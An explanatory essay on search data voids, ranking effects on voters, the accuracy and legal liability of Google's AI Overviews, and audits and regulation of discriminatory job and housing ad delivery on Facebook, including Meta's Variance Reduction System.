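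The most notorious case involves Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. In his manifesto he wrote that he had searched for "black on White crime" and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. The phrase was common among white supremacists, while criminologists and government statisticians tended to use other words. The search engine plausibly returned what Roof described, but the evidence is his own account, written years later. His account also doesn't establish that seeing government statistics first would have prevented the murders, since people who search for that phrase may already have encountered the ideas behind it.

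Experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023, provide better evidence that voids can mislead. They asked people to judge whether recent news articles were true and encouraged some participants to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, and the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. The standard advice to look things up can therefore backfire when a story is new and only unreliable sites have covered it.

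Google has added warnings for some of these queries, which alert users that something is missing but don't fill the void. Since 2021 it has told users when results on a breaking topic are changing quickly, and in 2022 it extended the notices to searches where its systems have little confidence in the results overall.

### Result order and votes

People favour results at the top of a page, so the order could matter even when every page is reputable. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched two or more candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone had access to the same pages, but the search engine ranked pages favouring one candidate first for some participants and pages favouring a rival first for others.

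The researchers reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This figure measures the relative growth in a candidate's support, not percentage points, so a rise from 50 supporters in every 100 people to 60 counts as 20%. Most of the American participants were judging an Australian election they knew little about. The effect was weaker among Indian voters, who were in the middle of a real campaign.

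A later experiment by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, which produced the 39% shift mentioned earlier, also tested ways to reduce it. A warning that the ranking was biased cut the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Alternating the candidates' pages in the results eliminated it. Google has replied that it has never re-ranked results to manipulate users' opinions. The experiments can't disprove this because they used a mock search engine.

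Robertson also led a 2023 study in *Nature*, which found that, on the whole, users chose more partisan material than Google showed them. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, several hundred Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the links in their search results, the links they clicked and the other sites they visited. Republicans and Democrats saw fairly similar news sources in their results, but they differed much more in what they clicked and what they read across the web. The same was true of unreliable news.

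This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps ordinary users in partisan bubbles. It is weaker evidence about rare queries, since one person's encounter with a data void would barely change an average over hundreds of people's everyday searches. It also can't show that the results were neutral, because Republicans and Democrats would still see similar pages if Google favoured one party's preferred sources for everybody.

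### AI summaries

With a list of links, the user decides what to read and whom to believe. Google's AI Overviews put a written answer above the list. They launched in the US in May 2024 and in Italy in March 2025 (Toniolo, 2026, *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*). Google says more than two billion people now see them.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google produces these summaries. Google's software first assesses whether a summary would be useful and is likely to be good. It then retrieves relevant web pages, and a version of Google's Gemini language model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. Google says the model generally doesn't make things up as other language models might, because it is supposed to rely on the retrieved pages and not on what it learned in training.

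AI summaries based on retrieved pages can still be wrong in several ways. Within days of the US launch of Google's AI Overviews, users were sharing one that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, apparently based on an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained that almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there was very little serious material on the question, a gap known as a data void. The system had found a satirical article from *The Onion* that a geology software company had republished. An ordinary results page would have shown the article under its headline, where most readers would have recognised the joke, but the summary removed that context.

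Reid said Google had made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and less use of user-written posts where they could mislead. She added that Overviews broke the company's content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique queries. That figure covers policy breaches, such as dangerous or obscene content, and doesn't measure accuracy.

### How often the summaries are wrong

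The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 85% of the answers were correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with its successor. But according to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the newer model's correct answers, up from 37% with the older model.

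Google said the study had "serious holes". The objection applies most to the estimate in Chandler's title, which applies the benchmark's error rate to everyday searches. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because they were difficult for language models, and few people ask Google anything like them. The improvement from 85% to 91% is more informative than either number alone, because both rounds used the same test.

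Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches, of which 13.7% produced an Overview. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries. The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the pages cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts from the model.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources conflicted on another 1.4%.

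The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers didn't check cited social media posts or YouTube videos, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. However, a supported claim can still be false. An Overview that accurately summarised *The Onion*'s satirical article on eating rocks would count as supported.

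Oumi's and Xu's figures are closer than they look. Oumi reported that about half of Overviews contained something their sources didn't support. Xu found an error rate of 11% per claim, but the average Overview made about 13 claims, so 58% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Someone who relies on a single sentence is therefore much less likely to encounter an unsupported claim than someone who relies on the whole answer.

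Better sources might not solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little relation to how faithfully the Overview represented them. The cited sites were more credible on average than the full first page of results, though slightly less so than the top three links. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page. The researchers also cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so fewer readers open the pages where they might notice a mistake.

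### Health advice, conspiracy theories and fraud

In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation into Google's AI Overviews on health. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients should do, because many struggle to keep up the weight they need for treatment. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a seriously ill person might have thought their results were fine. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources. It later stopped showing Overviews for some of the liver queries, but the *Guardian* found that slightly reworded queries could still produce them.

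In Xu's study, health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%. This is compatible with the *Guardian*'findings, because the *Guardian* was looking for dangerous errors and did not estimate how common they were, while Xu's figure comes from only 74 Overviews on trending health queries. The liver example also shows that checking claims one by one isn't enough, because every number in such a list could match its source and the answer could still mislead a patient.

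Overviews can also lend authority to fringe ideas. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents Australian research on what people see when they search for terms such as "15-minute cities", an urban planning approach that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to restrict movement. The word "some" in the title leaves open the possibility that Overviews do better on other topics.

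People can also exploit a data void to plant a false answer. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man posed as a professional American football player and used manipulated Overviews to back up his story. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Even if the allegations are true, it would be hard to separate the effect of the Overviews from that of his other lies. But the method takes little effort, because few other web pages describe an obscure person. Some newer ranking models may make it even easier. Rezk and colleagues note that adding chosen keywords to a page can inflate its score from the neural ranker they used.

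### False statements about people and companies

Many defamatory Overviews seem to come from mixing up two people or companies. In late 2025 an Overview wrongly described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, apparently by merging his biography with that of another man of the same surname. A First Nation community cancelled his concert after seeing it, and later apologised. Causation is unusually clear because the organisers gave the false information as their reason for cancelling. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) uses the term "entity conflation" for this kind of error, in which every fact in the answer may be true of somebody.

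Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms, but not Wolf River. The company says it lost customers as a result of the Overview. Google said that most Overviews are accurate, that mistakes can happen with any new technology, and that it fixed this one quickly after learning of it.

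In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, treating the summaries as the company's own words, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. Two publishers had brought the case, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Overviews had falsely linked them to scams. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). By October, a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester.

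The reasoning resembles that of the 2013 autocomplete ruling, but Google can less easily argue that an Overview only repeats what others have written. Autocomplete suggestions are usually phrases that people have typed, whereas the sentence linking the Munich publishers to scams may not have existed before Google's model generated it.

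## Why job and housing ads reach different groups

Critics of job and housing ads first objected to targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see an ad. They objected only later to delivery, in which the platform chooses which of those people see it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to target ads for housing, jobs or credit. This made deliberate discrimination harder but did not change delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues pointed out in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that such limits may make delivery matter more, because an advertiser who can't narrow the audience leaves more of the choice to the platform.

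### How an auction can split an audience

Facebook's ad auction adds a quality score to the usual product of bid and predicted response, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking. The quality score reflects how interesting or useful Facebook expects the ad to be. Most advertisers set a budget and let Facebook bid for them.

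Suppose an employer offers $1.00 per click for a job ad that anyone may see. The platform predicts that 2.2% of men and 1.8% of women will click, and the quality score adds 0.5 cents for everybody. The ad is worth 2.7 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 2.3 cents in one for a woman's. If the best competing ad is equally likely to be worth any amount from 2 to 3 cents, the job ad will win 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, the audience will be 70% male, even though the predicted click rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

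Even if the predictions in this example are perfectly accurate, the auction turns a small difference in average interest into a large difference in exposure, and most of the women who would have clicked never see the ad. This can happen even when the platform has no data on users' sex, if browsing history predicts clicks and differs between men and women.

Competition can also skew an audience. Suppose the platform predicts a 2% click rate for everyone, so the job ad is always worth 2.5 cents, but other advertisers pay more to reach women. If the best competing ad is worth 2 to 3 cents for men and 2.2 to 3.2 cents for women, the job ad will win 50% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. Its audience will be 62.5% male, even though the platform predicted the same click rate for men and women. Anyone who finds a skewed audience therefore has to work out which of these causes produced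 it.

### The first audits

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, noticed that a search for her name brought up an ad falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she searched for more than 2,000 names on Google and on Reuters.com, which carried Google's ads. On the Reuters site, names given mostly to Black babies were 25% more likely than names given mostly to white babies to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. An employer looking up a job applicant could easily have seen such an ad.

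The company behind most of these ads sold public records. It told Sweeney that it had given Google the same wordings for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. If so, Google's software may have learned which wording drew the most clicks for each name. Sweeney couldn't test this from outside Google, and Google denied that its ad system did any racial profiling.

Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta used simulated users in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), which gave them more control over the experiment. Their software ran 1,000 browsers, set the gender on Google to male for half and female for the other half, sent them all to the same job sites, and then recorded the ads they received on a news site. Ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. Since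 the browsers were otherwise alike, the gender setting must have caused the difference. But the experiment didn't show why the setting had this effect. The advertiser might have asked Google to target men, or other advertisers might have outbid it for women.

In 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published evidence that competition between advertisers can skew who sees a job ad. They ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, targeting both men and women. It reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women cost more to reach because other advertisers will pay more to show them ads. On this account, fewer women can see the ad even when no stereotype about women and science is involved.

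### Paired ads

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. Lambrecht and Tucker were therefore right that competition can skew an audience. A small employer might well reach fewer women than a large one with the same ad.

To find out whether Facebook's predictions also contribute, the researchers ran two different ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience. If more men are online that evening, or if a cosmetics company is outbidding everyone for women, both ads will reach more men. These outside influences affect both ads equally, so a difference between the two audiences is evidence that Facebook's predictions contribute, even if neither audience is 50% male.

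The usual test of whether such a difference could be chance is

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. If each ad reaches 1,000 people, of whom 55% are men for one ad and 48% for the other, Z is about 3.1. Ali and colleagues required at least 2.576, which corresponds to 99% confidence.

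Measuring race was harder because Facebook reports the sex and region of an ad's viewers but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and address. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, so they could infer a viewer's probable race from the region. They also built an audience with the regions swapped to check whether geography explained the difference. They had to discard the roughly 10% of views that came from outside these regions.

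Researchers began with an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. The first reached an audience that was over 75% male, and the second an audience that was over 90% female. The picture had much more effect than the text on who saw each ad. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a run, the two audiences switched within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

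This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the picture itself, without waiting for data on who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still detect the image. Among all US users, the invisible "masculine" pictures still reached a significantly higher share of men than the invisible "feminine" ones. Human viewers couldn't have caused that difference, so it must have come from Facebook's automated predictions.

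Job ads also reached different groups. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each, and linked every ad to real vacancies. The lumber industry ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75% Black.

For housing ads, the estimated share of white people in the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy. The 27% is less striking given that a control ad unrelated to housing reached a similar audience. But the two housing ads ran at the same time with the same targeting and budget, so the 22-point gap between them is hard to explain without Facebook's predictions.

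A few days before the study appeared, the US housing department sued Facebook over housing ads, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery contributed to discrimination. The study is strong evidence that delivery could skew an audience by race and sex without the advertiser's knowledge. It doesn't measure how skewed job and housing ads are in general, because the researchers designed the ads. A skewed audience for lumberjack jobs also isn't necessarily unlawful.

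### Jobs that need the same qualifications

US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, even if more of those people are men. Facebook could therefore have argued that its software was finding people with forestry experience. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by comparing ads for jobs with the same requirements at employers whose workforces differed.

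One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. Someone who can deliver groceries can deliver pizza, so a system that considered only qualifications should have shown both ads to about the same share of women. A second pair advertised software engineering jobs at Netflix, where women held 35% of technical posts, and at Nvidia, where women made up 19% of all employees. The third pair was for sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer.

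The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly in all nine runs, with more women seeing the ad for the employer or industry that already had more women. On LinkedIn, the difference was significant in only one of the nine runs, and just barely. Even if LinkedIn showed both ads to the same proportion of women, nine tests at the 5% level would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result.

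LinkedIn's result is less certain than Facebook's because the samples were smaller and LinkedIn withheld the location of 31% to 43% of viewers, which the researchers needed to infer sex. They could have missed a modest skew. Still, the contrast suggests that a large ad platform doesn't have to deliver job ads as unevenly as Facebook did.

Women may have been less interested in driving for Domino's, but interest isn't a qualification. If the software predicts low interest because few women have worked there, it helps keep the workforce as it is. Imana and colleagues argue that the law may forbid platforms from relying on such predictions, even when they increase clicks. It is unsettled whether the relevant statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, applies to ad platforms.

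The advertiser might also share the blame. The researchers had told Facebook to look for people likely to apply, as an ordinary employer would. When they told it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but for every job, at least two of the three runs still showed a significant skew. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing a different goal, but can't eliminate it.

### College ads

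The same three researchers later applied the method to race and higher education in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and none was very selective. The ads had near-identical wording, showed a campus or a logo, and targeted audiences made up equally of Black and white voters.

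In all six tests, a higher share of the for-profit college's audience was Black, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps widened when the researchers used pictures of students from the colleges' own advertising. Between Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, the gap was 7 percentage points in one run with plain ads and 11 points in a run with the colleges' pictures. The colleges' choice of pictures and Facebook's predictions seem to reinforce each other.

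Ads for for-profit colleges may harm the group that sees more of them. Imana and colleagues cite research linking these colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults than comparable colleges. They also tested ads for three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had attracted legal scrutiny, pairing each with an ad for a public university. The ad for DeVry University reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for its paired public university. The difference was significant for two of the three pairs.

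Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs because two colleges can differ in reputation or in how well people know them. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the 2021 one that the gap has no legitimate explanation. It does show that the problem extends beyond housing, jobs and credit, the only areas covered by the system that Meta, Facebook's parent company, began introducing in the US in 2023 to even out ad delivery.

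### Test ads in six countries

In Europe, campaigners based legal complaints on similar but simpler tests. Global Witness, a nonprofit, first advertised real UK vacancies on Facebook. According to Arab News, 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw its ad for nursery nurses were women. Global Witness asked Britain's equality and data protection regulators to investigate. Facebook replied that it tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

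The group then extended the tests to France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. Ekklesia, a British think tank, reported that across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic job ads, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teaching ads. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw a receptionist ad were women, and 79% of those who saw a chef ad were men. In France, only a quarter of the people who saw a pilot ad were women.

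The pattern varied by location. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* notes that women were 39% of those who saw the psychologist ad in India, but the majority in Europe and South Africa. One plausible explanation is that the system learns local habits rather than applying the same stereotype of each job everywhere.

These tests didn't match jobs by qualification, so part of the skew for mechanics could reflect who has the training. The same argument is difficult to make about receptionists. The mix of people online also couldn't explain why the audience in the same country was 97% female for one job and 21% for another. The tests are good evidence that Facebook's delivery depended on the job, but they can't show exactly why.

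### The Dutch and French decisions

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They alleged indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without justification.

Under EU equality law, a complainant only has to establish facts that make it reasonable to presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that it didn't discriminate. This rule matters a great deal when only the defendant can see how its software works.

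The Institute published its decision on February 18, 2025. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the reasoning. The Institute held that showing job ads to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so the company that provides it must not discriminate. It found that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, and that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, failed to rebut it. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that Meta hadn't shown it did so.

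Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the Institute as saying that Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. According to the Institute, Meta didn't refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. In 2023, Meta had publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That was true, but the complaint was about how the algorithm delivered the ads.

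To justify indirect discrimination, a defendant has to show that the practice is necessary. Meta might have argued that some skew is unavoidable if people are to see relevant ads, but Dotto reports that the company had already modified its algorithm for job ads in the US. Because the case was about exposure, the Institute could decide it on evidence of who had seen the ads, and the complainants didn't have to find a woman who had missed out on a job.

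The complaint also alleged age discrimination, because some age groups had seen the ads more than others. The Institute found no age discrimination, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. French law shifts the burden of proof as Dutch law does. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to report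 what it had done.

Meta rejected the finding on November 4, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. In the Dutch case, Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, Anadolu Ajansı reports.

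Neither decision can force Meta to change its software. The Dutch one isn't legally binding, although a court that later heard the case would have to consider it, and the French one makes recommendations. To force a change, the campaigners would have to sue or persuade a data protection regulator to act. The French deadline expired in early 2026. In an interview with Anadolu Ajansı that October, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent for holding large technology companies to equality law. The interview contained no report of a change in how Facebook delivers job ads in either country.

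## The repair of Meta's housing ads and what it achieved

The US government, unlike the Dutch and French bodies, could take Meta to court. Its case over housing ads led Meta to build a system that corrects a skewed audience while an ad is running. Outside researchers have since measured the system's effects.

### Two settlements

In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups that had sued it. In addition to the ban on targeting by age, sex and postcode, Facebook removed targeting options related to any group that the Fair Housing Act protects, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which kept many of the 2019 terms in force. Facebook also put all active housing ads in a library that anyone could search, and modified its Lookalike tool, which found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

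The modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, no longer considered traits such as age and sex. An outside audit still found demographic bias in the audiences the tool chose, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. If most of a landlord's tenants are white, people with similar online habits will tend to be white too, even if the software has no data on race.

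The US housing department had opened its own case in August 2018, over both targeting and delivery, and charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge. The two sides extended the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated, and on June 21, 2022 the Justice Department filed a suit and a settlement together. It alleged that Meta's algorithms used information related to sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to whom, and that this skewed the audience for housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegation.

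Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. That is a trivial sum for a company of its size, and the threat of a trial probably mattered more. Meta had until December 2022 to develop a fix for ad delivery. If the government found the fix inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go ahead. In January 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that set targets for the new system and put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads.

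### How the system measures a skew

Meta called its fix the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares the audience an ad has reached with the audience that was eligible to see it. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw:

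eligible ratio of a group = ads seen by eligible people in the group ÷ ads seen by all eligible people

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible for an ad, and in the past month each man saw 300 ads and each woman 200. Men saw 30,000 of the 50,000 ads, so the eligible ratio is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The target would therefore be for 60% of the ad's showings to go to men, although half of the eligible people are women. The baseline is practical because Meta has fewer chances to show an ad to someone who rarely opens Facebook. But using this baseline means treating any imbalance in who sees ads on the platform as fair.

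Once the ad is running, the system works out where its showings have gone:

delivery ratio of a group = showings of this ad to the group ÷ all showings of this ad

The variance, which isn't the quantity that statisticians call variance, is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for both men and women, and the delivery ratio is 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the baseline, 10% of the showings would have to move from women to men. Without the half, the formula would count each of those showings twice.

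Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and for race, using four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). A small group can be heavily underrepresented among the people shown an ad without raising the variance much. If 12% of the eligible audience is Black but only 2% of the showings go to Black users, the variance could be only 0.1, even though Black users received a sixth of their expected share.

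Users report their own sex, but Meta doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surname and postcode using a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In an invented example with two groups, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain postcode. The estimated odds that someone with that surname in that postcode is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. Meta assigns people to a group if the probability passes 50%. It uses the estimates only in aggregate, and adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to work out anyone's race.

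### How it corrects the skew

The system changes who sees an ad by adjusting the advertiser's bid in each auction. In the earlier example, the job ad was worth 2.7 cents when the viewer was a man and 2.3 cents when the viewer was a woman, so it won 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. If it were a housing ad, the system might multiply the bid by 0.92 for men and 1.08 for women. The ad would then be worth 2.48 cents for either sex and would win 48% of the auctions for each.

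In the real system, a trained model predicts whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the ad's variance. It uses the latest measurement of that variance and a list of numbers summarising the activity of the person viewing the page, but it doesn't receive the person's sex or race. Advertisers can't see the bid adjustments or what they cost.

Meta presented the system as an addition to its limits on targeting. Meta (2023) acknowledged, as Ali and colleagues had reported in 2019, that delivery could differ between groups even with those limits in place. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that approaches to fairness in digital advertising were still evolving but the company couldn't wait for consensus. In October 2023 Meta extended the system to US ads for jobs and credit, a step the settlement didn't require,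 and said it would soon do the same for housing and job ads in Canada.

### The targets and the paid reviewer

The settlement's targets specify the share of housing ads that must have a variance below a given limit. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported these results for ads with more than 1,000 showings between May and August 2024:

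| Variance limit | Target share of ads | Share Meta achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 showings. Ads with fewer showings than that had no target.

Guidehouse recalculated the percentages and matched Meta's exactly. But it used totals Meta supplied for each ad, so it checked Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Guidehouse couldn't get data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. It found some problems, including samples of eligible users that were smaller than Meta had requested, and showings that Meta left out because it didn't know the viewer's sex or postcode. Guidehouse calculated that these problems could not have made the difference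 between passing and failing.

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent. Imana and colleagues' more serious objection is that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on what the system cost advertisers. The settlement did let Guidehouse request more data and dispute a refusal, and Meta and the government would have to go to court if they couldn't resolve the dispute. But Guidehouse could request only data necessary to check the targets, which might not show whether more people were seeing housing ads.

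### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and declaring an ad turns the system on, so the researchers couldn't run a real housing ad without it. Instead, they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and two universities, and declared one copy of each as a housing ad. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure delivery by sex. Each ad had a budget of $20 for one day, and its audience came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

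Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the ads that used the system. This could make the system look better than it is, because it compares those ads' audiences with their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to accounts. The matched audience was about 43% Black and 45% male, compared with estimates of 42% and 45% from the ads. This agreement makes it very likely that the system brought audiences close to Meta's baseline.

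On average, the copy with the system reached 9.8% fewer people than the copy without it, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. These figures are less certain than the reduction in variance. The researchers showed the two copies to different people so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, and other advertisers may have wanted one group more than the other. Several of the ads were also chosen because they were likely to have a skewed audience, and a housing ad that needs less correction might lose less reach.

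Job and credit ads seem to have changed less than housing ads. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair ad's showings went to Black users. When the researchers declared it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43% or 44%. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share fell only to between 55% and 60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. A single ad shown to three audiences can't establish how well the system works for job ads in general, but the difference is large, and Meta had no legally binding targets for jobs or credit. Meta's change to US job ads suggested that the company could also reduce the skew in the Netherlands, but that change may have done much less than the one for housing.

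### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads. One reason is that the targets count showings, not people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the showings. If the eligible ratio is also half and half, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. The researchers recommend measuring how many different people in each group see an ad.

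Another problem is levelling down, which means making two groups equal by taking from the better-served group without giving the other any more. In the auction example, the system could leave the bid for women unchanged and multiply the bid for men by about 0.82. The ad would then be worth 2.3 cents for both sexes and win 30% of the auctions for each. The variance would be zero, but no more women would see the ad unless the money saved let it run for longer. Levelling down also occurs outside advertising. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) found cases where constraints meant to make a system fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off.

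Something similar happened in the tests, where fewer people in both groups saw the hair ad in four of the six comparisons when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure without a matching gain for the other. This hardly matters for a hair product, but the same drop for an affordable flat would mean fewer people of any race hearing about it. The researchers recommend that future settlements explicitly address this risk.

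Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 showings or a million. Because 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in theory correct only the small ads and leave the largest 19% alone. The researchers looked at nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and showings, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while correcting the delivery of only about a fifth of showings.

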